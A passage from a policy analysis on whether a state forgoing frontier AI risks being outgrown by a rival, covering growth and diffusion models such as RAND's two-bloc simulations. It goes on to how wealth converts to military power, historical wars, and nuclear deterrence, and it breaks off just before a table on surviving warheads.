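The country that leads early in AI may also not grow fastest later. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that authoritarian governments may be able to reinvest more of their output or ignore environmental rules. In the earlier example of an economy run by machines, a country that reinvests 40 per cent of its output grows at 40 per cent a year. It would take less than ten years to catch up with an economy twice its size that reinvests 30 per cent. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) finds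 a similar pattern in a simulation of the United States and China. The United States keeps a stable lead while AI works mainly as a tool for people, but China has more room to catch up once AI systems work independently and their number matters more.

### Copying, and the effort it would take to stop it

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to his argument. Followers can copy technologies that a leader has to discover, which helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States during the twentieth century. AI has also been easy to copy so far. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model using training methods that American companies had developed. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build. It included a graph of how performance improved as the model used more computing power on a question.

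To keep its technology from spreading abroad, a government would have to block deals that are profitable for its own companies. Foreign engineers can take apart robots sold abroad, and customers who rent an AI model can train their own models on its answers. The buyer and seller both gain from each deal, but the seller's country loses part of its lead. Davidson therefore thinks that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large and deliberate effort to keep its technology at home. The United States isn't currently organised for that. He can imagine such an effort after a coup by a small group, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

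He also expects much of the new production to happen outside the leading country, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. An American AI system might guide workers in a German factory as they build robots, so the next generation of robots would start out in Germany. If several American companies competed for this business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. A single American supplier could charge monopoly prices and might also program its systems not to help customers copy anything.

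Copying could still be too slow, even if nobody tried to prevent it. Suppose engineers need two years to understand a new product and make their own version. If the leader's economy doubles every twenty years, it grows by only 7 per cent in that time. If it doubles every year, it is four times as large by the time the copy is ready, and if it doubles every three months, it is 256 times as large. This assumes people do the copying at their usual speed. A country with good AI could shorten the delay by using it to help with copying. For a forgoing state, permission to use AI for copying could be worth more than permission to use it in offices.

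*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) contains a newer model of a leader and a follower, which covers AI capability rather than income. The follower advances through its own research and by copying, which closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. A forgoing state does no frontier research, so it advances only by copying. If the leader advances at a steady pace, the forgoing state ends up 1/δ months behind and stays there. Closing 5 per cent of the gap each month would leave it 20 months behind, and closing 14 per cent would leave it about seven. If the leader speeds up, the gap in capability widens again. In the model's main version, the race ends when the first country reaches a final milestone. The paper states that this ending is an assumption rather than a result.

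The copiers have recently been catching up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses figures from Stanford's AI Index to compare the best American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare rival models' answers, the American lead fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent by February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Part of this narrowing is probably an effect of the tests, since two models that both score near the maximum can't be far apart. The figures also come from a period when people still did most of the research, so they are weak evidence about a leader whose AI improves itself.

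The leader also has to get its technology into use at home before it can grow faster, and slow adoption would give others time to catch up. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the current evidence on the speed of adoption mixed. The question may be hard to settle in advance, because very capable systems might remove the obstacles to their own use.

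The remaining objection Davidson considers is that forming a bloc to outgrow everyone else would set a precedent. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to start. Davidson doubts that it would stop them, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a single country's government could prevent its own regions from breaking away. But a state that had forgone frontier AI would be an obvious candidate to be among the 25 left behind, since it would be the bloc member without frontier AI of its own.

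### RAND's model of two blocs

Davidson treats each economy as one number. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, instead divides the leader's advantage into parts and traces how they reinforce one another. The leader and the follower can each be a country or a bloc. Sytsma calls the lead a decisive economic advantage if these feedbacks keep widening it until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

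The model follows gaps rather than levels, and it measures them in natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means equality, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person is a weighted sum:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Δκ is the gap in ordinary capital such as factories and buildings, Δx is the gap in the quality of technology, and Δz is the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI is at work in the economy. The weight α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If the leader's technology becomes twice as good and nothing else changes, its income per person rises to 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times the follower's. Better technology also makes new factories more profitable, and once investment has caught up, the ratio reaches 2.

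Three equations describe how the gaps change over time, with Δh as the gap in computing hardware:

dΔx/dt = φ + λ_x Δx + βΔz

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λ_z Δz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λ_h Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. What happens after that depends on the feedbacks.

In the technology equation, λ_x is the effect of a technology lead on itself. A negative value means the follower catches up by copying, and at −0.14 the gap halves about every five years. A positive value means better AI helps the leader build even better AI, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. The term βΔz represents learning by doing, in which a country that uses more AI collects more experience and data for improving it.

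Better technology also encourages wider use, and ρ measures how strongly. A lead in deployment fades at the rate λ_z as the follower adopts AI too. The τ term slows deployment when the leader tries to use more AI than its hardware can run. Only AI that actually runs produces learning, so Δh then replaces Δz in the technology equation.

The last equation links income to hardware, because a richer country can buy more chips and data centres. The strength of this effect is μ, and the country's hardware lead fades at the rate λ_h as others build their own.

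When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only if both of these hold:

λ_x + λ_z < 0

λ_x × λ_z > β × ρ

Suppose that leads in technology and deployment would each fade at 20 per cent a year if left alone, so the product of the two rates is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps close. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps widen, even though neither lead could sustain itself. Technology promotes use and use improves technology, which widens the gaps faster than copying narrows them. Sytsma calls this a flywheel. In an intelligence explosion, λ_x is positive while λ_z is always negative, so their product is negative and the second condition fails immediately.

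When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, a different loop matters. Without an intelligence explosion, the gaps widen if

β × μ > λ_x × (λ_h + μ)

The leader spends its income on hardware and uses the hardware to run more AI. The experience it gains improves the technology and raises its income again. A chip shortage can therefore help the leader stay ahead, because the leader can afford enough chips before its rivals can.

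### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over a simulated twenty years, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. The runs cover eight scenarios, which combine four lengths of head start with fast or slow investment. The gaps closed in 20 to 24 per cent of runs in each scenario. The table gives the share of runs in which the leader became at least a hundred times as rich per person as the follower.

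| Length of head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A hundredfold gap matches the last row of the earlier compounding table. If a leader that far ahead spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its annual hardware budget would be ten times the follower's entire annual output.

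Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold mark, 1,942 (96 per cent) included an intelligence explosion. These runs took about ten years on average to reach it. Another 80 got there through the loop between income and hardware, and only two through the flywheel alone. A longer head start and faster investment made extreme gaps more common but had little effect on whether the gaps closed.

### How much depends on the ranges

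These shares depend on the range chosen for λ_x, so they should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma draws λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five eighths of that range is positive. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs therefore started from the assumption of an intelligence explosion, which guaranteed that the gaps would widen. The figures below separate these runs from the rest. They are approximate because they use the expected number of draws in each group.

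| Outcome after 20 years | With an intelligence explosion (about 2,500 runs) | Without one (about 1,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps close | none | 56% |
| Gaps widen but stay below a hundredfold | 22% | 38% |
| Gap reaches a hundredfold | 78% | 5% |

Lowering the chance of an intelligence explosion to 10 per cent, while keeping all the other ranges the same, reduces the chance of a hundredfold gap from one half to about 13 per cent. Without an intelligence explosion, the most common result is that the follower catches up.

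In the runs where the gaps widened but stayed below the hundredfold mark, the leader's income per person after twenty years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. The United States is already further ahead of China than that in total output. Sytsma's test for widening depends on the direction of change but not its speed, so it includes some runs in which the gap grows extremely slowly. For example, with λ_x at −0.15, λ_h at −0.20, μ at 0.05 and β at 0.5, the condition for widening barely holds (0.025 against 0.0225), and the gap in logarithms takes about 85 years to double.

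The ranges for β and ρ run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma admits that no evidence supports any particular value. They are generous compared with the ranges for copying. The fastest fading the model allows is 30 per cent a year for technology and 36 per cent for deployment, which multiply to 0.108. The product of β and ρ exceeds this in about 65 per cent of draws, so when hardware is plentiful, the flywheel usually outpaces even the fastest copying. Scarce hardware prevents more of these runs from becoming extreme.

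The upper limit of 0.50 for λ_x also contains a guess about diffusion. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. The report then assumes that half of that progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the resulting lead survives copying:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The figure of 1.4 is the current yearly rate of software progress, expressed as a logarithm. If only a tenth of the lead survived copying, the limit would be 0.21. The share that survives is an assumption in the model, and it is the quantity Davidson was most unsure about.

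The model also seems to use this result incorrectly. The calculation gives the distance by which the leader pulls further ahead each year, but λ_x is the rate at which an existing lead multiplies. The two agree only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. With this corrected, a leader at the upper limit, gaining 0.53 every year, would still be a hundred times ahead in about nine years. But a small lead would grow at a steady pace instead of growing faster as it got larger.

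### Acting late

Sytsma also tests two policies that begin once the leader is five times as rich per person. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the expansion of its hardware. Ecosystem containment tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The test covers only runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, and the table shows how often each policy kept the gap below that level for the full twenty years.

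| Policy and strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

During an intelligence explosion, even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by little more than a year in runs where it didn't prevent the gap. Strong denial applied much earlier worked about a quarter of the time. The encouraging figures in the last column come from only about eighty runs, because few runs without an intelligence explosion reached a hundredfold gap.

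Both policies work by slowing the leader down, and a forgoing state could hardly carry them out alone. It would need help from the protector or from a group of countries that controls the supply of chips. The model leaves out alliances, so it can't show how likely such help would be. It also leaves out third countries, including a protector whose growth might offset the rival's.

### Limits on a permanent lead

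The RAND model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. In an appendix, Sytsma tests a weaker assumption, that AI and people are imperfect substitutes. A lead in deployment then matters less while people still do much of the work. For example, if AI contributes as much as people do, a small lead has half the effect it has in the main model. Sytsma concludes that this reduction disappears as AI spreads, but that is true only if AI remains a fairly good substitute for people. If human work remains a bottleneck, as in the earlier example with fixed proportions, a lead in deployment eventually stops mattering.

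Trade hardly appears in the model either. The model accounts for copying only in the rates at which gaps fade, and the follower doesn't buy AI services from the leader. A forgoing state that rents the leader's models would start with almost no gap in technology, though it might still lack the hardware to use them widely. Sytsma notes that trade could make both sides richer, but that a follower that can buy AI may have less reason to develop its own. Skilled people might also move to the richer bloc, which would widen the gap.

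Sytsma says in the introductory summary that falling behind is essentially permanent once the feedbacks take hold. In the concluding chapter, Sytsma is more cautious and says that a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent, because conditions can change and a follower may be able to contest it. The mathematics supports the cautious version. The equations assume that the follower copies at the same rate however far behind it is. If copying became easier as the gap grew, the gap would stop widening at some large but finite size.

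Another reason Davidson doubts that growth alone could make a lead permanent is that the leader will eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and then others can catch up. To keep its lead, it would have to use its temporary advantage to take something others can't copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest mineral deposits, sites for power stations, patents, and solar farms on the high seas or in space. Davidson considers space by far the most important of these, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output could make its share permanent by taking 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent could take more than its share, or whether the others would see it coming and stop it.

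## How wealth becomes military power

A rival's extra wealth doesn't endanger a state that forgoes AI growth until the rival turns some of that wealth into armed force. In *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of a 2001 book, the political scientist John Mearsheimer distinguishes latent power, the social and economic resources for building an army, from military power, which consists of things like armoured divisions and nuclear weapons. Converting latent power into military power takes years, and a rich state may do it badly or choose not to do it.

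### From output to armed force

Three formulas describe the process:

spending = output × share the government collects × share of revenue that goes to the forces

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − yearly loss) + spending

military power = stock × skill in using it

A government that collects 30 per cent of output and gives a tenth of that to its forces has a military burden of 3 per cent. Military spending is output multiplied by these two shares, so a very low value for either share can cancel a large lead in output. The spending builds a stock of ships, bases, ammunition and trained people, which shrinks each year as equipment wears out or becomes obsolete and soldiers leave.

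A large economy may not produce what a military needs. A country that earns most of its income from software and banking has plenty to tax, but if it lacks shipyards or explosives factories, it must build them or find a foreign supplier before it can turn that money into military power. Comparing military budgets at market exchange rates also makes poorer countries look weaker than they are, because soldiers and shells cost less there.

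Governments differ greatly in how much of their country's output they can collect. Rich states today mostly do this well, and the worst failures are historical. AI could make collection easier or harder. If income moves from millions of wage earners to a few AI companies, the tax office has fewer taxpayers to monitor, but those taxpayers have better lawyers and more political influence.

The share of national income that goes to the armed forces is a political choice, and growing richer doesn't usually raise it. Records for up to 146 countries between 1816 and 2007 show that states devote a smaller share of income to the military when they are rich relative to their opponents. Japan kept its military spending at around 1 per cent of GDP for decades while it had the second-largest economy. Applying a rival's current share to its future GDP may therefore overestimate its forces. But a low share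 also leaves room to increase spending later. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, after the government decided it needed them.

Complicated weapons take longer to stockpile, and rich countries prefer them. In the same records, spending per soldier rises faster than income per head as countries develop.

Skill is the hardest term to measure. Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that armies have survived modern firepower only by mastering cover, dispersion and close cooperation between infantry, tanks and artillery. Many well-equipped armies never learned to do this.

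### Two states over twenty years

Suppose two states start with equal economies and equal forces. Each spends 3 per cent of GDP on its forces and loses 7 per cent of its military stock a year, so half of what it buys today will be gone in nine or ten years. The rival's economy grows by 10 per cent a year and the forgoing state's by 2 per cent. Both start with a military stock worth a third of GDP, the level that a state growing at 2 per cent can sustain (3 / (2 + 7)).

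| Year | GDP ratio | Stock ratio | Burden the forgoing state needs to match the rival's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 6.4% |
| 15 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 9.3% |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 13.6% |

After ten years the rival's economy is more than twice as large, but its military stock is only about 30 per cent larger, because both states still own much of what they bought when they were nearly equal. In the long run the stock ratio lags the GDP ratio by about eight years. A government that watched only its rival's forces would see little to worry about in the first decade.

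The size of the gap affects the delay less than one might expect, but it affects the burden a great deal. The next table shows the same calculation for a smaller gap and for explosive growth. In each case, the starting stock is one that the slower rate would sustain.

| Growth rates | Year | GDP ratio | Stock ratio | Burden needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% against 2% | 10 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.0% |
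| 5% against 2% | 20 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 5.4% |
| 30% against 3% | 10 | 10 | 3.0 | 31% |
| 30% against 3% | 20 | 105 | 29 | more than its whole GDP |

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the standard figures for military burdens. For 2024 it put the world average at 2.5 per cent of GDP, the United States at 3.4, China at about 1.7, Germany at 1.9, Japan at 1.4 and Poland at 4.2. Russia, in the third year of a major war, spent about 7.1 per cent. Israel had the second-highest burden in the world at 8.8 per cent, after Ukraine at 34. A burden of 13.6 per cent is therefore higher than that of any state that was not fighting a war for survival.

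A poorer state can sometimes keep up with a richer one by spending a larger share of its output on the military. The Soviet Union kept up with a much richer opponent for decades, and Western estimates put its military spending in the 1980s at around 15 per cent of output or more. This left less for Soviet consumers, and few governments that answer to voters could do the same in peacetime.

NATO members promised in June 2025 to spend 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 points for core defence and up to 1.5 for related items such as infrastructure and protection against cyberattacks. In the main example, a state that forgoes frontier AI and spends 3.5 per cent of GDP on its forces would match its rival's spending for two years. If it put the full 5 per cent into its forces, it could do so for almost seven. If the rival's economy grew by 5 per cent a year and its own by 2, spending 5 per cent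 of GDP would nearly suffice for the whole twenty years. The military case against forgoing frontier AI is therefore weak at the growth gaps most economists forecast and very strong at the gaps Davidson describes.

All of this assumes that the rival keeps its burden at 3 per cent. If it doubled the burden in year 10, its stock by year 20 would be 4.4 times the forgoing state's instead of 2.5 times, and the forgoing state would have to spend 27 per cent of its GDP to match the rival's spending. A rival with a fast-growing economy can double its burden and still leave its citizens richer every year.

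The forgoing state may not have to match its rival. By an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, and in the main example the rival reaches that ratio only in year 23. But the rule applies to the forces where the fighting happens, and an attacker can concentrate its forces there. The calculation also leaves out the protector, which may be growing as fast as the rival.

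### Measures of power

GDP is the usual shorthand for latent power, but some scholars think it is a poor measure. Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* that it counts a country's assets and ignores its liabilities. A government with a billion poor people has to feed, police and protect them before it can spend anything on a navy. Beckley would prefer to subtract these costs directly, but good records of them don't exist for most of history, so he multiplies GDP by GDP per head instead. GDP per head serves as a rough measure of how efficiently a state uses its resources, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of Beckley's later book. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth agree with Beckley that total GDP makes China look stronger than it is.

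Anders, Fariss and Markowitz (2020), in *Bread Before Guns or Butter*, do the subtraction in a simpler way:

surplus = GDP − cost of subsistence per person × population

People have to eat before the state can arm, so only the surplus is available for weapons or for comfort.

In year 20 of the main example, the rival's GDP is 4.5 times the forgoing state's. If the populations are equal, its GDP per head is also 4.5 times as high, and Beckley's index gives a ratio of 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20. The surplus measure gives nearly the same ratio as GDP. With a starting income of $40,000 per person in both countries and a subsistence cost of $1,000 per person a year, the surplus ratio in year 20 is 4.6.

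The ratio of 20 comes from multiplying by GDP per head, which the theory doesn't require. Multiplying by its square root, for example, would give a ratio of 9.6. The index ranks states, so a ratio of 20 doesn't mean twenty times as many tanks or a twentyfold chance of winning. The ratio probably also exaggerates the gap between two developed countries. The forgoing state's income in year 20 is about $59,000 per person, nearly 50% higher than at the start. It still has its engineers, roads and schools, and the lack of these is the main reason poor countries fight badly.

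Beckley's evidence for that reason comes partly from an earlier study. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) summarises it as showing that a poor country can spend heavily on its forces and still lose to a rich one, because it lacks the tools and the educated officers. Beckley also tested whether democracy and Western culture explain military success. Neither explained the differences between countries once he held GDP per head constant, and democracy even seemed to make countries weaker.

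In Beckley's comparison of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past two hundred years, his index predicted the winner more often than total GDP did. Total GDP is mainly wrong when a large, poor country faces a smaller, rich one. The surplus measure deals with an earlier step, since it estimates what a state could spend on arms rather than who will win a war.

These tests share a selection problem. A state that knows it would lose usually gives way without a fight, so the records contain too many contests in which both sides thought they had a chance. Win rates may therefore understate how much wealth matters, because a rich state gets many of its concessions without fighting. That would be bad for a forgoing state, which has as much reason to fear pressure as invasion.

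### Britain and Qing China

The First Opium War of 1839 to 1842 is the classic case of a smaller economy defeating a larger one. Britain fought Qing China over trade and China's attempt to suppress opium imports. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that in 1820 China produced about a third of world output and Britain about a twentieth. The table uses his estimates from before and after the war to show the size of China's economy as a multiple of Britain's. These figures are rough, and later historians have revised them.

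| Measure | 1820 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Total GDP | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| GDP per head | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Surplus, if subsistence costs $400 a year | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Surplus, if subsistence costs $550 a year | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Measured by total GDP, China was far stronger than Britain at the time of the First Opium War, which Britain won. Beckley's index comes much closer to the actual outcome, but on these estimates it still puts China ahead in 1820 and the two states level in 1850, so it doesn't show Britain as the stronger state during the war either. The surplus measure can show either state as the stronger, depending on the assumed cost of subsistence. Maddison put Chinese income at $600 per person (in 1990 prices), which is so close to subsistence that a small change in that assumption reverses the result.

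The Qing state failed most obviously at collecting revenue. It took in about 40 million taels of silver a year, worth perhaps £13 million, from some 400 million people. The British government raised around £50 million from fewer than 30 million people, more than fifty times as much per person. China's economy was about four times the size of Britain's, but its central government had only about a quarter of the income. The Qing nominally had some 800,000 soldiers, but they were scattered across the empire, badly paid and armed with old weapons.

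Britain needed to convert very little of its wealth into military power. The first expedition carried about 4,000 troops, and a few steamships came with it or soon after. The most effective was the *Nemesis*, an iron vessel built for the East India Company by a commercial shipyard near Liverpool. It drew so little water that it could fight in rivers where ordinary warships would have run aground. In January 1841 it destroyed war junks near the mouth of the Pearl River. The next year steamers towed sailing warships up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the fleet blocked the canal that carried grain to Beijing. The Qing government signed a peace treaty within weeks. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) cites the historian Daniel Headrick, who counted steamships and quinine among the inventions that extended Europe's military reach.

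Britain converted its industrial wealth into military power quickly, which is the worrying part for the argument about AI. Its civilian industry already made steam engines and iron hulls, so it didn't have to invent a military technology or wait for a stock of it to build up, and a few iron steamers in the right river were enough. In the stock formula, this would look like a trivial increase in spending. The formula treats all units of stock as equally good, which is reasonable for two states with similar weapons but badly wrong when one side has weapons the other can't counter.

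China's later attempts to catch up had the opposite problem, because it acquired a stock of modern weapons without the skill or organisation to use it. From the 1860s Qing officials built arsenals and a navy yard and bought foreign ships. By 1894 their northern fleet had two German-built battleships larger than anything in the Japanese navy. Japan, whose economy was about a fifth the size of China's on Maddison's figures, destroyed or captured most of that fleet within six months. The Chinese ships were short of proper shells, and the other regional fleets mostly stayed away.

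### When the richer side loses

Vietnam is the best-known defeat of a rich country by a poor one. The American economy was more than a hundred times the size of North Vietnam's, and The Wilson Quarterly reports that Beckley treats the war as an exception. Russia also lost to Japan in 1905, although its economy was about three times as large and its income per head was similar, so every measure discussed here would have wrongly predicted a Russian victory. In Afghanistan, too, the United States and its allies left in 2021 after twenty years, and the Taliban took the capital before they had finished withdrawing.

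In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted conflicts between very unequal sides from 1800 to 1998, judging strength by armed forces and population rather than wealth. The stronger side won about 70 per cent of them. After 1950, however, the weaker side won slightly more than half.

In such wars, the stronger side was usually fighting far from home for something it could live without, while the weaker side was fighting for its own country. A forgoing state might find this encouraging, because it would be in the weaker side's position if attacked. But Vietnam lost well over a million lives in winning its war, and Afghanistan's government and cities fell to the invaders within weeks, before the long resistance began. A security guarantee is meant to prevent the invasion, which is much better for the state than having the invaders eventually leave, as they often do.

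Wealth matters more in long wars between industrial states. The Allies had a large economic advantage over Germany and its partners when the First World War began, and the advantage grew, especially after the United States replaced a defeated Russia in 1917. This economic advantage decided the war only after four years, when attempts to win by purely military means had failed. A poorer state with a good army could have won before then, and Germany nearly did in 1914. A rival that is slow to convert its wealth into military power might lose a short war that it would have won had the fighting lasted longer.

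### Why modern forces are slow to build

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, 2019) argues that copying weapons has become much harder since the nineteenth century. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, making every older battleship obsolete, and Germany had ships of the same type in service by 1909. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, but its nearest Chinese equivalent, the J-20, did not enter service until 2017 and at first depended on Russian engines. China had spies, stolen files and a far larger industrial base than imperial Germany, but according to Gilli and Gilli it lacked the experience that engineers build up over decades of making and repairing such machines. Much of this experience is never recorded in blueprints, and an aircraft with many thousands of closely matched parts can fail because of any one of them.

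Brooks and Wohlforth reached a similar conclusion about China's prospects as a superpower in a 2016 article. In the 1930s, a state with enough factories could become a first-rank military power within a few years. A country now also needs advanced technologies and long experience of using them together, which economic growth does not immediately provide. On this view, the eight-year delay in the worked example is too short for a rival that starts without them.

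Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) gives a more general account, based on how much a new way of fighting costs and how far a military must reorganise to adopt it. Expensive innovations favour rich states, while those that require reorganisation often favour newcomers, because established forces have officers whose careers depend on the old methods. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain built the first, but the United States and Japan went furthest in organising their fleets around them.

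This research weakens the argument against a guarantee less than it first seems. Gilli and Gilli wrote about a follower copying a leader, and in the bargain the follower is the forgoing state. Advanced weapons are hard to build, which slows a newly rich rival but also stops the forgoing state from copying the rival's weapons once it has them. The forgoing state would probably have to buy such weapons from its protector. A rival such as China also wouldn't start from nothing, because it already makes stealth aircraft and aircraft carriers.

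### Whether AI shortens the delay

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the investor who proposed the offer to China discussed earlier, expects AI to remove most of this delay. Amadori and colleagues quote his prediction that, within years, "pre-superintelligence militaries would become hopelessly outclassed." He also thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI rapidly improves itself. He describes superhuman hackers attacking an opponent's systems and robots building billions of drones. If he is right, almost none of the eight years of warning in the example would remain.

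AI could speed up the design, production and use of weapons. These speedups would affect different terms in the formulas, and the case for some is stronger than for others.

On design, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast, so that ten years bring a century's worth of progress. The American navy is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to serve for decades. Before the last one was first deployed, the science of detecting them would have advanced far beyond what their designers expected. Whether AI will speed up science that much is debatable. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote a warning by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI might let researchers make good predictions from wrong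 theories and so keep those theories longer.

Even after very fast research produces a design, a state still has to build the fleet. But faster science could destroy the value of old weapons before anyone has built many new ones, as the submarine example shows. In the stock formula, this raises the yearly loss. If both states in the main example lost 25 per cent of their stock a year instead of 7, the rival's stock would be 1.7 times the forgoing state's after ten years instead of 1.3 times, and 3.5 times after twenty instead of 2.5. Forces bought while the two states were equal would protect the forgoing state for less time.

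Aschenbrenner's case depends on robots most at the production stage. If automated factories halved the cost of the rival's weapons from year 10, the effect would be the same as doubling its burden, and the stock ratio in year 20 would again be 4.4. Cheap weapons already shorten conversion without such factories. Bego (2026), in a Chatham House paper on investment in defence technology, describes how Ukraine has used large numbers of disposable drones alongside commercial systems such as Starlink. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Bego thinks this boom could help smaller states catch up, which would favour a forgoing state that may still use AI in its weapons. But she also lists opaque procurement rules among the obstacles, and faster factories would not change those rules.

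Cyber operations need the least conversion, because a state can run them on computers it already owns. Pruet and colleagues count cybersecurity among the narrow areas where AI has improved especially quickly. They also propose measuring the time between a government's decision to take over computing capacity for national purposes and when that capacity is ready. A state with huge commercial data centres and a short delay could expand its cyber forces in weeks. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argued that such operations rarely achieve speed, intensity and control together. AI may loosen that constraint, since much of the slowness came from the human work of finding a way in. But even after shutting down a power grid, an attacker would still need soldiers to hold the territory.

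AI might improve military skill suddenly rather than gradually. Pruet and colleagues describe military plans that contain traps, which are moves that look good to an opponent who doesn't think several steps further ahead. A side whose AI plans just far enough ahead to detect a trap can set it for an opponent whose AI doesn't, so a small difference in computing could produce a large difference on the battlefield.

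The sceptics' reply concerns organisations more than machines. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well forces assimilate it, and compared a force that can't to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. This is Horowitz's argument applied to AI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon adds that a state cannot rehearse a complicated disarming attack under real conditions, while the defender can use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks. He is writing about attacks on nuclear forces, but decoys and disconnected networks also protect conventional ones.

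Much depends on whether AI can also do the organisational work. If people must still approve the budgets, test the weapons and retrain the officers, Danzig's bottleneck remains however clever the designs are. If AI takes over most of that work, past delays become a poor guide, and a government willing to skip tests and approvals would gain most. Aschenbrenner assumes superintelligence and predicts its military consequences, so the slow history of the F-22 and the J-20 doesn't refute him. But that history gives a forgoing state reason to ask for evidence of faster conversion, such as shorter times from design to deployment, before it assumes that all of a rival's growth will become military power.

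## Whether nuclear weapons limit the effect of a wealth gap

A rival may turn its extra wealth into a much larger army and still not dare to attack a state that could destroy some of its cities with nuclear weapons. If nuclear weapons deter attacks in this way, a growing gap in conventional forces matters much less to a state that has them. But some of the weapons have to survive an attack, and some writers expect advanced AI to find or stop them all.

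### How a poor state can deter a rich one

A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back with a devastating nuclear strike. Before nuclear weapons, an attacker usually had to beat the enemy's army to reach the cities behind it. A nuclear missile can reach those cities while the army is still fighting, and a state can still launch missiles after losing every battle. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in the 1960s, and James Fearon applies it to AI in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his 2025 chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues.

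Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which a strong wrestler can win without caring much about the prize. He compares nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side with the weaker army can still raise its bid. A state defending its own existence will usually accept more risk than an attacker that could withdraw, even if the attacker is ten times as rich.

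If a state can land twenty warheads on a rival's cities, it hardly matters whether the rival has 500 warheads or 5,000. The extra 4,500 help the rival only if they can destroy some of those twenty before launch.

Fearon's main example is North Korea. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, also use it in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They say the United States and South Korea together have a thousand-to-one economic advantage over North Korea, yet neither country can make it do much it doesn't want to do. The example is weaker than it looks, because nobody invaded North Korea in the fifty years before its first nuclear test in 2006 either, when it already had China as an ally and Seoul within range of its artillery. Russia is better evidence. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but Washington has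 armed Ukraine since 2022 without sending its own forces to fight, largely for fear of nuclear war.

### Counting the warheads that get through

Suppose the forgoing state has W warheads. The rival destroys a share p of them before launch and intercepts a share q of the rest:

warheads that arrive = W × (1 − p) × (1 − q)

The table uses invented numbers for a state with 200 warheads.

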